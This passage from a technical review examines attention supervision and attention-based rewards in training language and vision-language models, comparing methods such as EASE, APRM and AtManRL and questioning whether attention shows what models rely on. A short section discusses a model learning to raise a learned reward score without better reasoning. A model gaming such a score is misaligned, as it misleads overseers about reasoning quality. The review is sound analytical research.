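Supervision raised the scores by 4.9 to 8.3 points. A model that learned to predict the same rationales as a separate task improved less (middle column), so the extra labels alone do not explain the gain. About 100 rationales were enough for a gain of roughly 2.5 points.

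To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn to find the one whose masking lowered the model's confidence the most. They then counted how many words a reader would have to check, in descending order of attention weight, to reach that word. On GFBF, supervising attention cut the count from 8.46 to 2.02 when the model was right. On MPQA, the supervised model's count was 16.98, and 0.688 of its attention weight lay on words ranked above the most influential one, compared with about 0.5 for random weights. Yet human judges preferred its attention to the ordinary model's in 34.7% of comparisons, and preferred the ordinary model's in only 18.0%.

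This is the clearest evidence that attention can be plausible without being faithful. The same training made attention faithful on one dataset, while on the other it produced better answers and more convincing attention that was still a poor guide to what the model relied on. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from the length of the rationales, which average under two words in GFBF and over four in MPQA. Longer rationales may include words the model doesn't need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". The test may also contribute to the difference, since masking one word of a long phrase has little effect if the other words carry the same meaning.

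### Satisfying the loss without relying on the evidence

A transformer's many layers give it more ways to meet the target without changing what it relies on. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024), the researchers trained a transformer to classify film-review sentences while supervising the attention in its top layer. They scored how well its attention picked out the words people had marked, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The score rose from 35.6 to 78.6.

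They then applied methods that trace each word's influence through the whole network. One of these scores rose slightly, from 59.0 to 64.5, and another stayed at about 58. Training had mostly changed the model's top layer, after earlier layers had already mixed the words' information. The model still improved on reviews from other sources by an average of 0.2 to 2.1 points, largely because fewer training runs turned out badly. Supervision can therefore help for reasons that have little to do with the marked words.

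The benefit also varies between models. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, supervised the last layer of four small transformers on six datasets, which they divided into 14 tasks. Their loss treats each token as a separate yes-or-no question. Attention weights can't fully satisfy this loss when a rationale has several tokens, because the weights on those tokens can't all be close to 1.

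One task was to decide whether a sentence contains an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. The table gives each supervised model's F1 score divided by that of the same model without supervision:

| Model | Same topics as in training | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| ModernBERT | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.93 |

BERT's F1 score on new topics rose from 0.69 to about 0.79, which closed most of the gap to its score on familiar ones. The rationales may have made it rely less on words specific to the training topics. The other three models got slightly worse on new topics, although with three runs each, most of those drops could be due to chance. Average scores improved on six to eight of the 14 tasks, depending on the model.

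Kamp and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how much supervision helps and whether the rationale alone is enough for the model to predict the label, a property called sufficiency. They had expected supervision to help most where the rationale was sufficient. A developer can't yet use sufficiency to predict which rationales are worth training on.

### EASE

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attend to Evidence*, added attention supervision to training with verifier rewards, which by themselves don't depend on where an answer came from. They worked with models that answer questions about images and handle each patch of an image as a token. They first examined 903 responses from a model trained on verifier rewards alone, and found that it hallucinated more often when its attention was further from the evidence. Their method, EASE, is meant to reduce that distance.

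Other AI models supplied many of the evidence labels. GPT-4.1-mini received a question with its correct answer and listed the fewest visible things someone would need to check. Two more models drew boxes around these things, and a fourth rejected boxes that didn't help verify the answer. The full pool had about 128,000 labelled examples and cost about $48 in fees. Three students audited 1,000 of the examples and judged 95.3% of the boxes valid.

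EASE converts each box into a Gaussian target that is highest at the centre and fades toward the edges, with standard deviations equal to a quarter of the box's width and height. If an answer needs several boxes, each gets the same total weight. EASE also spreads 10% of the target evenly over the whole image, so that training penalises attention to the background without forbidding it.

For up to 64 tokens of each response, EASE reads the attention weights from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, averages them over the heads and rescales those on the image to sum to 1. The loss therefore influences where in the image the model attends, but not how much it attends to the image as a whole. The full loss is:

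loss = reinforcement-learning loss + λ · average KL(model ‖ target)

The average covers only responses with a verifier reward of 1, a restriction called the "gate", and λ is 0.001. The gate keeps EASE from training the model to attend to the right place while writing a wrong answer. About 47% of the responses passed the gate, and 92% of the groups of responses to the same question contained at least one that passed.

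The KL term here has the model's weights first, the reverse of the order used above, and this changes which errors it penalizes most. In the train example, spreading 10% of the target evenly gives about (0.48, 0.48, 0.03). The penalty is then 0.64 for weights of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), with almost nothing on the journey time, and 1.38 for weights of (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), mostly on the ticket price. In the other order, the penalties are 1.57 and 0.76. EASE thus penalizes attention to irrelevant regions more than missing some of the evidence.

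The main comparison is with DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to each question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. EASE used DAPO too, with the same questions and verifier, and added only the attention term. These are average scores on 11 benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | DAPO | DAPO with EASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.8 | 70.5 | 73.4 |
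| Qwen3-VL-4B | 68.1 | 75.7 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.4 | 78.4 | 80.9 |

EASE outperformed DAPO on every benchmark for every model. The gains were larger on questions that the 4B model had rarely or never answered correctly before training (3.4 to 3.8 points) than on questions it had nearly always answered correctly (1.6 points).

### What the gains depend on

Hu and colleagues retrained the 4B model with parts of the method changed, and averaged its scores on three of the benchmarks:

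| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full EASE | 81.8 |
| Boxes moved slightly in half of the examples | 81.2 |
| Opposite order in the KL term | 81.0 |
| No weight spread over the background | 79.8 |
| DAPO, no attention supervision | 79.6 |
| Hard-edged boxes | 79.3 |
| No gate | 78.4 |
| Attention from the final layer | 78.1 |
| Boxes moved off the evidence | 76.3 |
| Boxes in random places | 76.2 |

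Wrong boxes did worse than no supervision, so location clearly matters. This control is important because earlier methods failed it. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) reports that two methods for making image models more sensitive to human-marked regions gained about as much from random regions.

The table also shows that supervision can easily do harm. The model did worse than with ordinary training when supervision used hard edges, was applied to the final layer, or had no gate. The final-layer result may help explain why last-layer experiments on text classifiers had such mixed results. *EASE-TTT* (2026), a separate method that trains attention toward selected passages of a long text, also worked best in intermediate layers. It did better than training the model to predict the words of the same passages, so its benefit came from more than extra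 exposure to the evidence.

Unlike most earlier work, the EASE study also tested whether the model relied on the marked evidence. When the researchers masked the evidence in 1,000 new images, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 10.9% with EASE and from 79.0% to 19.6% with DAPO. Masking an irrelevant region of the same size lowered accuracy only to 76.1% and 73.4%, respectively. The EASE model therefore depended more on the marked regions than the DAPO model did, and had not just rearranged its attention to reduce the loss. Blocking attention to the evidence in the supervised layer alone lowered EASE's accuracy much less, to 74.4%, presumably because the information also travels through other layers.

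It is less certain whether the reasoning improved. GPT-5.4-mini compared pairs of responses that had both reached the right answer, and preferred EASE's in 83.3% of cases and DAPO's in 5.2%. But the judge also received the marked evidence, so it may have favoured responses that mentioned the regions EASE had trained the model to attend to. The model could also attend to the right evidence and still make a reasoning error. In one geometry problem, it identified the relevant parts of the diagram and correctly calculated that the angle at the centre of a circle was 54°. It then gave the angle at the circumference as 54° too, instead of half that, 27°.

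A second team has partly replicated the gains. Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, ran the EASE code on a smaller dataset of about 8,000 questions and found an advantage of 2.52 points over DAPO on natural-image benchmarks. Some of that advantage came from avoiding damage, because DAPO had left their model slightly worse than before. On a wider set of 25 benchmarks, the model averaged 62.9 with EASE, compared with 62.7 before this training and 63.5 with a different reinforcement-learning set-up that did not target attention. The original gains may depend on the larger dataset, the choice of benchmarks, or both.

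### Is marked evidence the right target?

The evidence a person marks isn't always the only valid evidence. If the question is whether a photograph was taken in winter, a person might mark the snow, while a model could correctly use the bare trees. Training the model to attend to the marked evidence would then penalise a sound way of reaching the answer. It could also discourage the model from using context that people take in but don't think to mark.

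Ferreira and colleagues found signs that this training can hurt performance. When they forced their classifier to match human rationales throughout the network, rather than only in the top layer, the methods for tracing influence showed that it relied more on the marked words. But the unmarked words had evidently been useful, because the classifier's F1 score fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on the original test and by 1.5 to 2.5 points on reviews from the other four sources.

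An alternative is to identify important evidence by its effect on models' answers. In *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (Jojic, Li and Zhou, 2026), an image-editing model repainted one object at a time, and the researchers kept the regions where the change made two large models less likely to answer correctly. They used these regions to supervise the final-layer attention of Qwen3-VL-8B, and compared the regions with boxes that other models had drawn on request. The last column gives the overlap between each kind of label and human-marked regions on 50 questions, calculated as the area they share divided by the total area they cover together.

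| Source of the labels | Change in accuracy from supervision (points) | Overlap with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| VisCoT | −1.49 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | −1.31 | 0.38 |
| MOLMO2 | +0.69 | 0.63 |
| Repainting test | +3.47 | 0.74 |

Jojic and colleagues present the repainted regions as a different target from human evidence, but the labels that helped most were also closest to what people marked. The result could therefore mean only that accurate labels work better than inaccurate ones. Training on the human marks would have helped to settle this, but the researchers did not try it. The repainting test can also misidentify the evidence. When the question is whether an object casts a shadow, the test may select the object and leave out the shadow. In counting questions, it may select the background, because repainting the background can add more objects to count.

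Berger and colleagues object to fixing attention targets in advance, since several lines of reasoning may lead to the correct answer. They instead rewarded a model for attending to whatever it mentioned in its own reasoning, and it averaged 64.3 on the 25 benchmarks. When they took the target regions from the wording of the question, the average was 63.3, below the 63.5 they got without any attention reward.

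## The case for using attention in reinforcement learning

EASE needs labels that mark the evidence. Several other methods from 2025 and 2026 bring attention into reinforcement learning without such labels, in four different ways:

- Attention decides which tokens or steps of a response receive the credit for a right answer.
- Training acts on the attention weights themselves, preserving patterns that accompanied right answers and moving away from those that accompanied wrong ones.
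- A separate network reads the attention weights and hidden states behind a response and gives it a score, which counts toward the reward.
- The reward measures how much the answer depends on the written reasoning, using a mask that hides reasoning tokens from attention.

All of these methods build on ordinary training with a verifier reward. In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to a question and a program checks each answer. Each response then receives an advantage:

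advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of four responses are right, the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the right responses have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones have an advantage of −1. Training makes the tokens of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so training gives the tokens of a decisive step no more weight than filler words.

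### Extra credit for preplan and anchor tokens

*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to find the tokens that shape a response and gives them extra credit. The method first sorts a model's attention heads by how far back they attend on average. It puts the heads with the shortest reach in a local group and those with the longest reach in a global group, then averages the weights within each group.

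The first of their two metrics, the windowed average attention distance, measures how far back a token looks in the local heads:

distance = w₁ · min(d₁, 10) + w₂ · min(d₂, 10) + …

Here the w's are the token's weights on earlier tokens and the d's are how many positions back those tokens are. If a token puts 0.6 of its weight on the previous token, 0.3 on the one before that and 0.1 on a token 40 positions back, the weighted distance is 0.6 + 0.6 + 1 = 2.2. Without the cap at 10, the last token would contribute 4 instead of 1. The weighted distance tends to peak where a new phrase begins, and Li and colleagues call the tokens at these points preplan tokens.

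The second metric, future attention influence, is the average weight that a token receives in the global heads from the tokens 10 to 50 positions after it. Tokens with high influence, called anchors, are often definitions, intermediate results or decisions. In 70 sampled problems, 52.5% of influence peaks fell on or just after a distance peak, compared with the 36.9% expected by chance. The "preplan-and-anchor rhythm" is therefore a real tendency, but almost half of the anchors don't follow it.

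In training, the model writes its responses and the program checks them as usual. A copy of the model reads each question and finished response once and records the attention weights from five of its middle layers. The method selects either the 40% of tokens where the distance changes most from one token to the next or the 40% with the most influence. If the response has a positive advantage, the method multiplies the selected tokens' advantage by 1.5. In the example with four responses, the selected tokens in the right responses have an advantage of 1.5 and the other tokens in those responses have 1, while every token in the wrong responses stays at −1.

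A third version combines the two metrics. When the words just before an anchor largely determine it, part of its bonus goes to the preplan token that introduced it. These are the average scores of Qwen3-8B-Base on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Tokens with extra credit | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 39.4 |
| Random tokens | 39.6 |
| Tokens the model was least certain about | 40.1 |
| Preplan tokens | 41.3 |
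| Anchors | 42.1 |
| Combined version, top 40% | 43.2 |
| Combined version, top 20% | 40.6 |
| Combined version, top 60% | 40.2 |
| Combined version, all tokens | 39.8 |
| Combined version, bottom 40% | 32.5 |

Giving extra credit to the lowest-ranked tokens seriously hurt performance, so the ranking carries information about where credit belongs. The size of the benefit is less certain. The gain is 3.8 points at 40% but only about 1 point at 20% or 60%, and such a sharp peak suggests that some of the gain at 40% comes from luck or tuning.

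The bonus also doesn't depend on whether a step is valid. If a model cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, later tokens may well attend to that step, making it an anchor. Because the answer is right, training would then reinforce the invalid step more strongly than ordinary GRPO does.

### Other ways to direct the credit

*AttnPO* (Nie, Ding et al., 2026) uses attention to make reasoning shorter. The researchers had three large models label steps as essential or redundant in responses to 300 fairly easy questions. They then looked for attention heads that attend more to essential steps while the model writes its final solution. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best head gave more attention to the essential step than to the redundant one in 95% of pairs. The training reward favours short correct responses. When a correct response has a positive advantage, AttnPO reduces the credit for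 steps that receive little attention from these heads. When a correct response has a negative advantage because it is long, AttnPO removes the penalty from the steps the heads attend to.

The paper reports that the smaller model gained 7.3 points over its score before any of this training, but the same reward without attention gained 7.7 points. Adding attention made responses 23% shorter in the smaller model and 31% shorter in one with seven billion parameters, while lowering accuracy by about half a point in each.

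*Attention as a Compass* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AttnRL, a method that uses attention to decide where to explore. It ranks the steps of a response by how much attention they receive from later steps, takes the top 20% and branches off new attempts from the two earliest of these. The value of a step is the share of attempts passing through it that reach the right answer. If that share falls from three in four to one in four after a step, the step loses credit. Credit therefore depends on checked answers, while attention is used to choose where to test the reasoning. The seven-billion-parameter model averaged 68.7 on six benchmarks, compared with 66.9 for an earlier branching method and 66.3 for GRPO. AttnRL also changed how it selects problems, so the choice of branching points doesn't account for all of the gain.

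*VAttnPO* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the correct answer to assign credit to individual tokens in responses to questions about images. The method feeds the correct answer to the model and records how the model's attention spreads over the image. It compares this reference with the attention of each token in the model's own responses. A token gains credit if its attention is closer to the reference than the response's average, and loses credit if it is further away. The gains and losses cancel out, so the average advantage of the response still comes from the verifier.

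This method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average on six benchmarks from 70.97 with GRPO to 73.50. The average was 70.46 when the image positions in the reference were shuffled and 68.92 when the reference was made from a wrong answer, so the method needs a reference that points to the right places. On two other models the gains were 0.91 and 0.56 points. Zheng and colleagues describe attention as "neither a causal explanation nor a certificate of correctness".

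### Training the attention weights themselves

In the methods above, training changes attention weights only as a side effect of making some tokens more likely. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Attention Learning*, add a term that acts on the weights directly:

loss = reinforcement-learning loss + λ · advantage · JSD(new weights, old weights)

The old weights are the last layer's attention weights from when the model wrote the response, averaged over heads. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the old and current weights. Suppose a token's old weights on two parts of an image were 0.7 and 0.3, and an update has moved both to 0.5. The divergence is about 0.021. With an advantage of 1, the change adds 0.021λ to the loss, and with an advantage of −1 it subtracts the same amount. Training therefore discourages changes to the old attention if the answer was right and encourages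 them if it was wrong.

The term does less than the phrase "reinforced attention" suggests. Its gradient is zero when the new and old weights are identical, so it has no effect until other parts of the training have moved the weights. For right answers, it can hold attention near a successful pattern but cannot strengthen that pattern. For wrong answers, it pushes attention away from the old pattern without directing it toward a better one.

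Even so, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored higher with this term than with GRPO alone on all eight image benchmarks and six of seven video benchmarks. On V*, which tests how well a model finds small details in images, it scored 73.3 against 68.6. GRPO alone had lowered the score from 70.7, so part of that gap comes from avoiding the drop. The study includes no version that holds attention steady regardless of the reward, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit depends on knowing which answers were right.

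A version trained to answer without writing any reasoning still beat ordinary GRPO on five of the seven video benchmarks. The method therefore appears to improve perception, but it is unclear whether it improves reasoning.

### APRM

Han, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, make a more ambitious proposal, which is to reward the model's internal computation. Their Attention Process Reward Model (APRM) is a separate network of about 46 million parameters that turns the internals behind a response into a single score:

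1. It takes the last layer's hidden states and one table of attention weights, averaged over all heads in the last few layers.
2. It combines each token's hidden state with the attention-weighted average of the hidden states that the token attends to.
3. It condenses the tokens into 64 "concepts". Each concept is a weighted average of tokens, and training determines the weights.
4. It condenses the attention table in the same way, into a 64 × 64 table of links between concepts, and keeps the 16 strongest links from each concept.
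5. Eight further layers pass information between linked concepts, with stronger links passing on more.
6. It averages the resulting concept vectors, also takes their largest values, and converts both into a score.

The model being trained supplies the examples. It writes several responses to each question, and the answer checker labels them right or wrong. APRM then learns from two losses. The ranking loss compares a right response with a wrong one to the same question:

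ranking loss = max(0, 0.2 − (score of right response − score of wrong response))

If the right response scores 0.5 and the wrong one 0.4, the ranking loss is 0.1. It reaches zero once the right response leads by 0.2. The counterfactual loss has the same form, but compares a right response with a copy that has the same hidden states and a damaged attention table, with tokens missing, tokens shuffled or noise added. Its weight is 0.05, compared with 1 for the ranking loss. Nobody labels the reasoning as good or bad, so APRM learns to predict correct answers, and any sensitivity to sound reasoning is a by-product.

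During reinforcement learning, APRM adds a correction to each response's advantage:

new advantage = old advantage + β · (score − group average score)

Suppose APRM scores the four responses with advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1 at 0.8, 0.2, 0 and −0.2. The average score is 0.2, so with β at 0.3 the corrections are 0.18, 0, −0.06 and −0.12. The new advantages are 1.18, 1, −1.06 and −1.12. The main effect is to rank one right response above another that the answer checker had treated as equal.

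### How large the gains are

Han and colleagues added APRM to three reinforcement-learning methods on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and to two of them on Qwen3-4B-Base. Their main result was an average gain of 2.88 percentage points in pass@8, the share of problems for which at least one of eight responses is right. The average share of right responses, avg@8, rose by only about 0.77 points, so APRM helped more with finding an occasional right answer than with answering reliably.

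The average also depends heavily on a few problems, because it gives four benchmarks equal weight and two of them are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, and the gain there was two problems in each of four comparisons and one problem in the fifth. AIME and the 40-problem AMC benchmark together account for more than three-quarters of the 2.88 points. On the two larger benchmarks, the average gain in pass@8 was about 1.3 points.

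The results also vary with β. On the three benchmarks where Han and colleagues varied it, the smaller model's average pass@8 was 58.1% with β at 0.3, 55.5% at 0.2 and 57.7% at 0.1, compared with 54.5% without APRM. Results at neighbouring settings differ by about as much as the headline gain. The evidence that APRM improves pass@8 is stronger than the evidence for the size of the improvement, since a later test on Qwen3.5-2B also found gains, of 4.8 points in mathematics and 3.0 in programming.

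### Whether APRM needs attention

To test whether APRM uses attention, the researchers shuffled the attention table and left the hidden states alone. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the right response scores higher than the wrong one:

| Scorer | Normal attention | Shuffled attention |
|---|---|---|
| APRM for Qwen3-1.7B | 78.55% | 62.54% |
| The same without the counterfactual loss | 76.43% | 76.16% |
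| APRM for Qwen3-4B | 85.33% | 75.72% |

The counterfactual loss trains APRM to react to shuffled attention, so shuffling should cause a large drop, like the one from 78.55% to 62.54%, whether or not attention is informative. The scorer trained without that loss is a better test, and it reached 76.43% while barely using the attention table. This suggests that attention adds about two points to what the hidden states provide. Even that gain is uncertain, because changing the number of concepts from 64 to 32 or 128 lowers the score by more than five points.

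A second comparison is more favourable to attention. On Qwen3.5-2B, APRM ranked 91.93% of mathematics pairs correctly, while a network of nearly the same size that used only hidden states got 84.39% right. But that network also lacked the attention-based concept modelling, so the gap may come partly from a better way of summarising the tokens. Testing a scorer with the same concepts but no attention table would separate the two explanations. Han and colleagues also don't report any reinforcement learning using a scorer without attention, so nobody knows how much of the 2.88 points came from attention.

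They also tested whether the score reflects the quality of the reasoning. Another language model, GLM-5.1, rated 1,200 responses per model from 0 to 10. Among correct responses, APRM's score correlated with GLM-5.1's ratings of overall quality at 0.36 to 0.40, so it distinguishes between responses that a verifier scores the same.

Adding APRM's score to a regression that already included the question, the correctness of the answer and the length of the response raised R², the share of the variation in quality that the regression explains, by only about 0.02. The increase was small partly because the other factors already explained most of the variation, about 79% for one model and 85% for the other, as the reported correlations imply. APRM explained about a tenth of the rest. The judge had access to each answer's correctness, so its ratings probably followed correctness more closely than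 an independent assessment of the reasoning would. The regression also leaves out token probabilities, so the extra 0.02 might reflect the model's confidence.

### The argument from hidden differences

Han and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to reward attention. They prove that two different attention matrices can produce the same layer output, a version of the non-identifiability result for long inputs. They infer that different internal reasoning can lead to the same text and therefore the same reward. They call this "textual reward aliasing" and propose APRM to tell such cases apart.

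The proof doesn't support that conclusion. If two attention matrices produce the same layer output, everything computed from that output is the same, including the final answer. A scorer could still prefer one matrix, but the difference between them doesn't affect the answer, so it cannot by itself make the reasoning better. The difference could matter on another input, but the score doesn't measure that.

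A second difficulty is that the case that motivates APRM, where the same words have different reasoning behind them, cannot arise within the groups of responses it scores. Each group contains only responses that the same version of the model wrote to the same question. A model that reads the same question and response twice computes the same attention weights, apart from rounding, so responses in a group with identical text have identical internals and get identical scores.

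According to a second proposition, internal signals add information if they help predict quality once the existing signals are known. This is true by definition, so the case rests on the experiments. The only existing signals in the regression were correctness and length, which leave out most of what the text contains. Attention could still be useful because it makes some properties of a text easier to detect than from the words alone. That is a good practical reason to use it, whether or not the model does any reasoning that is missing from the text.

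### Rewarding reasoning that the answer depends on

*AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) changes a model's attention to test whether its answer depends on its written reasoning. It first applies a mask that lowers the attention scores of all reasoning tokens, cutting each token's weight to about 2% of its former size before the softmax rescales the weights. It then adjusts the mask over 200 steps to make the answer probable again. This should restore attention to the tokens the answer depends on, while the rest can stay masked. The method turns the mask into a "saliency" reward and adds it to the reward for a correct answer.

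The aim is to reward responses in which much of the reasoning has to be restored. But the published formula gives the highest value when the tokens stay hidden, so either the formula or the description must be wrong.

Llama-3.2-3B wrote shorter reasoning after this training than after training on answers alone. It averaged 104 tokens instead of 187 on grade-school word problems, and 130 instead of 240 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of questions it answered correctly at least once in four attempts differed by less than half a percentage point on each test.

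Höth and colleagues argue that saliency is necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning, and they leave a test of faithfulness to future work. For example, if the reasoning ends with "so the total is 42", the answer will depend heavily on that sentence, however the model arrived at 42. They also warn that the reward may discourage remarks such as "wait", which add little to the final answer but can mark the point where a model notices a mistake.

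### What the answer checker still decides

In all seven methods, the link to correctness comes from known answers, and attention changes how training uses them. The difference is clearest when every response to a question is right or every response is wrong, so that the checker gives no reason to prefer one to another:

| Method | Role of the answer check | Effect of attention when all answers are equally right or wrong |
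|---|---|---|
| Preplan-and-anchor | Sets the advantage that attention multiplies | None |
| AttnPO | Sets the reward, together with length | None if all are wrong; redistributes the length reward if all are right |
| AttnRL | Gives each step its value | None |
| VAttnPO | Sets each response's average advantage | Can still move credit between tokens |
| Reinforced Attention Learning | Decides whether to preserve or change attention | None |
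| APRM | Labels the scorer's training data and sets the main advantage | None, because the method switches the score off |
| AtManRL | Supplies one of two rewards | Can still favour some responses over others |

The entries for VAttnPO and AtManRL follow from their published formulas, which add the attention signal to the advantage or reward whether or not the answers differ.

These methods use a program to verify the final answer and attention to guess which parts of the response, or which of several right responses, deserve the credit. A good guess can make training more efficient. But none of the methods uses attention to establish that a step is valid. If the program accepts a right answer reached by bad reasoning, attention can't correct the error, and it may give the bad step extra credit.

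### Whether the signal survives training

A score that predicts right answers may stop predicting them once a model has trained to raise it. APRM has this problem because the model's attention patterns change as it learns. Han and colleagues therefore periodically retrain APRM on new responses labeled by the answer checker. Because APRM needs these labels throughout training, it couldn't replace the checker.

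Average APRM scores rose between these updates, which the researchers interpret as continued improvement in reasoning. The rise shows that the model learned to write responses that APRM scores higher. Those responses might contain better reasoning, or they might have features that accompanied right answers in APRM's training data and are easier to produce than right answers. The gains in accuracy suggest that the score didn't become useless, but the main reward, which was for right answers, could also explain them. Scores from before and after an update can't be compared, because each update changes their scale.

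Nie and colleagues offer some evidence that attention patterns can be stable. After 500 and 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the heads' accuracy at separating essential from redundant steps still correlated above 0.85 with their accuracy before training. But the reward depended only on correctness and length, so changing what those heads attended to would not have raised it. The result shows that the signal persists through ordinary training, which is an easier test than training that rewards the signal itself.

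The risk also depends on how the method uses attention in training. Preplan-and-anchor and VAttnPO treat attention as a fixed measurement, so training can't adjust the weights directly to increase the reward, but it can still favour kinds of text that produce high measurements. Reinforced Attention Learning trains the attention weights directly, so there is less reason to treat them afterwards as an independent record of what the model used. More generally, training can make attention weights misrepresent what a model relies on.

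A direct test would be to keep APRM fixed, continue training the model to raise its APRM score, and regularly check whether the score still separates correct responses from incorrect ones. Judges who don't know the scores could then compare the reasoning in correct responses from before and after this additional training. Han and colleagues report neither check, and none of the seven studies trained a model with more than about eight billion parameters.

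## Whether attending to the right evidence means using it

Much of the case for training attention toward the evidence assumes that a model will use the evidence it attends to. Researchers can test this when they know which part of the input holds the answer, by comparing how much attention that part receives when the model is right and when it is wrong. If the assumption is correct, most wrong answers should occur when the model attends to other parts of the input.

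### Attention to the evidence behind wrong answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, made this comparison with models that answer questions about images. They used a dataset in which people had drawn boxes around the region that holds the answer, such as a line of text on a scanned receipt. For each layer, they compared the attention on patches inside the boxes with the attention on the rest of the image. The early layers attended mainly to the question. In the deeper layers, attention concentrated on the boxed region whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

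They conclude that the models often perceive the evidence but fail to use it. The attention weights don't establish that the models perceive it. A high weight on a patch shows that a head drew on that position, but not that the model could make out what was printed there. A model that finds the right line on a receipt but misreads a digit may produce the same attention map as one that reads the line correctly.

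Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Magnifying What Matters*, found nearly the same pattern when models read text from images. They turned the passages for HotpotQA questions into images of pages, which lets a model take in a long text with fewer tokens. In the first half of the layers, the evidence received no more attention than the rest of the page. From the middle layers on, it received much more, even when the answer was wrong. Attention to the evidence differed modestly between right and wrong answers, most visibly in two closely related models, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Glyph.

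The researchers then redrew the pages with the evidence in text 1.5 times as large and asked Qwen3-VL-8B the 1,000 questions again. Accuracy rose from 31.5% to 47.9%. The model corrected 219 of its 685 wrong answers, about a third, but got 55 of the 315 it had answered correctly wrong. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had located the evidence without using it. A simpler explanation for many of these cases is that the original print was too small. It was in a nine-pixel font, so the model may have attended to the right words without being able to read them.

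Another result from the same study suggests that the model doesn't always find the evidence either. When the page held only the two paragraphs needed for the answer, Qwen3-VL-8B had an F1 score of 67.0, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer. Adding eight irrelevant paragraphs cut the score to 39.4. A model that reliably found the evidence should have lost much less. Averages can hide this problem, because a model that attends strongly to one of the two paragraphs and skips the other still shows above-average attention to the evidence as a whole.

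A model's attention map can show where the evidence is even when the model fails to use it. Liu and colleagues darkened the parts of each image that received little attention and asked the question again, which raised the share of exactly matching answers by 3.6 to 11.1 points in eight models. For four of the eight, including the one with the largest gain, they had to take the attention from a different model, so those gains don't show that the model had found the evidence itself. The other four gained 4.6 to 6.5 points. Just telling the models to attend to the evidence changed their scores by less than a point. Zeng and colleagues got a similar result by enlarging the words that Qwen3-VL-8B had attended to most. Its F1 score on HotpotQA rose from 39.7 to 46.9, compared with 41.8 when they enlarged random words.

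Some of this attention may come too late to affect the answer. In *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed the image's contribution from the hidden states of one layer at a time, scaled every edit to the same strength, and measured how much the model's yes-or-no answer shifted. In six models, the edit had 14 to 26 times as much effect before a certain layer as after it. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, that boundary was layer 12. Liu and colleagues, who used the same model for their main layer-by-layer curves, give layers 16 to 26 as examples of where attention concentrates on the evidence. The clearest attention maps may therefore come from layers where this kind of edit has little effect on the answer. Other edits might have more effect there, and the two studies used different questions.

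Zhou and colleagues also examined attention maps in four models, using 300 examples for each. They compared a model's attention to an object when it correctly reported the object and when it missed it. When a model reported an absent object, they checked whether it had attended to things that usually appear with that object. They found no rule for correcting answers that held across models and types of error, and they left attention out of their correction method.

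### Comparing the evidence with its competitors

Most of a page or photograph is irrelevant to any given question, so the evidence can easily receive far more attention than the background, even when a misleading detail receives more attention than the evidence. Attention is more closely tied to success when researchers compare the evidence with plausible competitors.

*Mind's Eye* allows such a comparison because its visual puzzles, such as mental rotation and paper folding, are multiple-choice. On 200 puzzles, the researchers measured how much attention each answer option received while the model wrote its reasoning. Attention to the correct option correlated with answering correctly at 0.34, or 0.41 when the weights were normalised differently. When the model was right, the correct option received 0.24 of the attention and the other options averaged 0.16. When it was wrong, the option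 it chose received 0.18 and the correct one 0.17.

The researchers conclude that models can find the relevant information but can't reason over it reliably. Their figures for wrong answers don't fit that conclusion well, because the model's attention had not singled out the correct option in those cases. The chosen option had a clear lead in attention only when the answer was right, so attention wasn't simply following the model's choice.

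The paper gives an accuracy of 35.7% for the quarter of puzzles with the most attention to the correct option, compared with over 80% for people. The 35.7% must be a mistake, because the model answered 87 of the 200 puzzles correctly (43.5%), and a positive correlation should put the top quarter above that average. If the attention scores of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.34 implies an accuracy of about 66% in the top quarter. This is still well below the human level, so the finding that attention to the right option isn't enough still holds.

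*MM-OPD* (Tong, Lou and colleagues, 2026) looked at competing statements inside the model's own reasoning. Models were 10.2 to 23.6 points more accurate, depending on the model and dataset, when a caption or the code that draws a chart replaced the image. In one case with an image, the model wrote down the relevant values in the right order but then built a valid argument on a misleading detail instead.

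The study measured how strongly Qwen3.5-4B's answers attended to statements of correct and misleading evidence on 600 examples. With images, the misleading statements received more attention in every full-attention layer, while with captions or code, the correct statements received more. This suggests that attention can reveal when a model has picked the wrong premise from its own notes. However, the study compared different input formats, not right and wrong answers to the same input, so the change of format may have affected attention and accuracy separately.

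### When more attention means the wrong task

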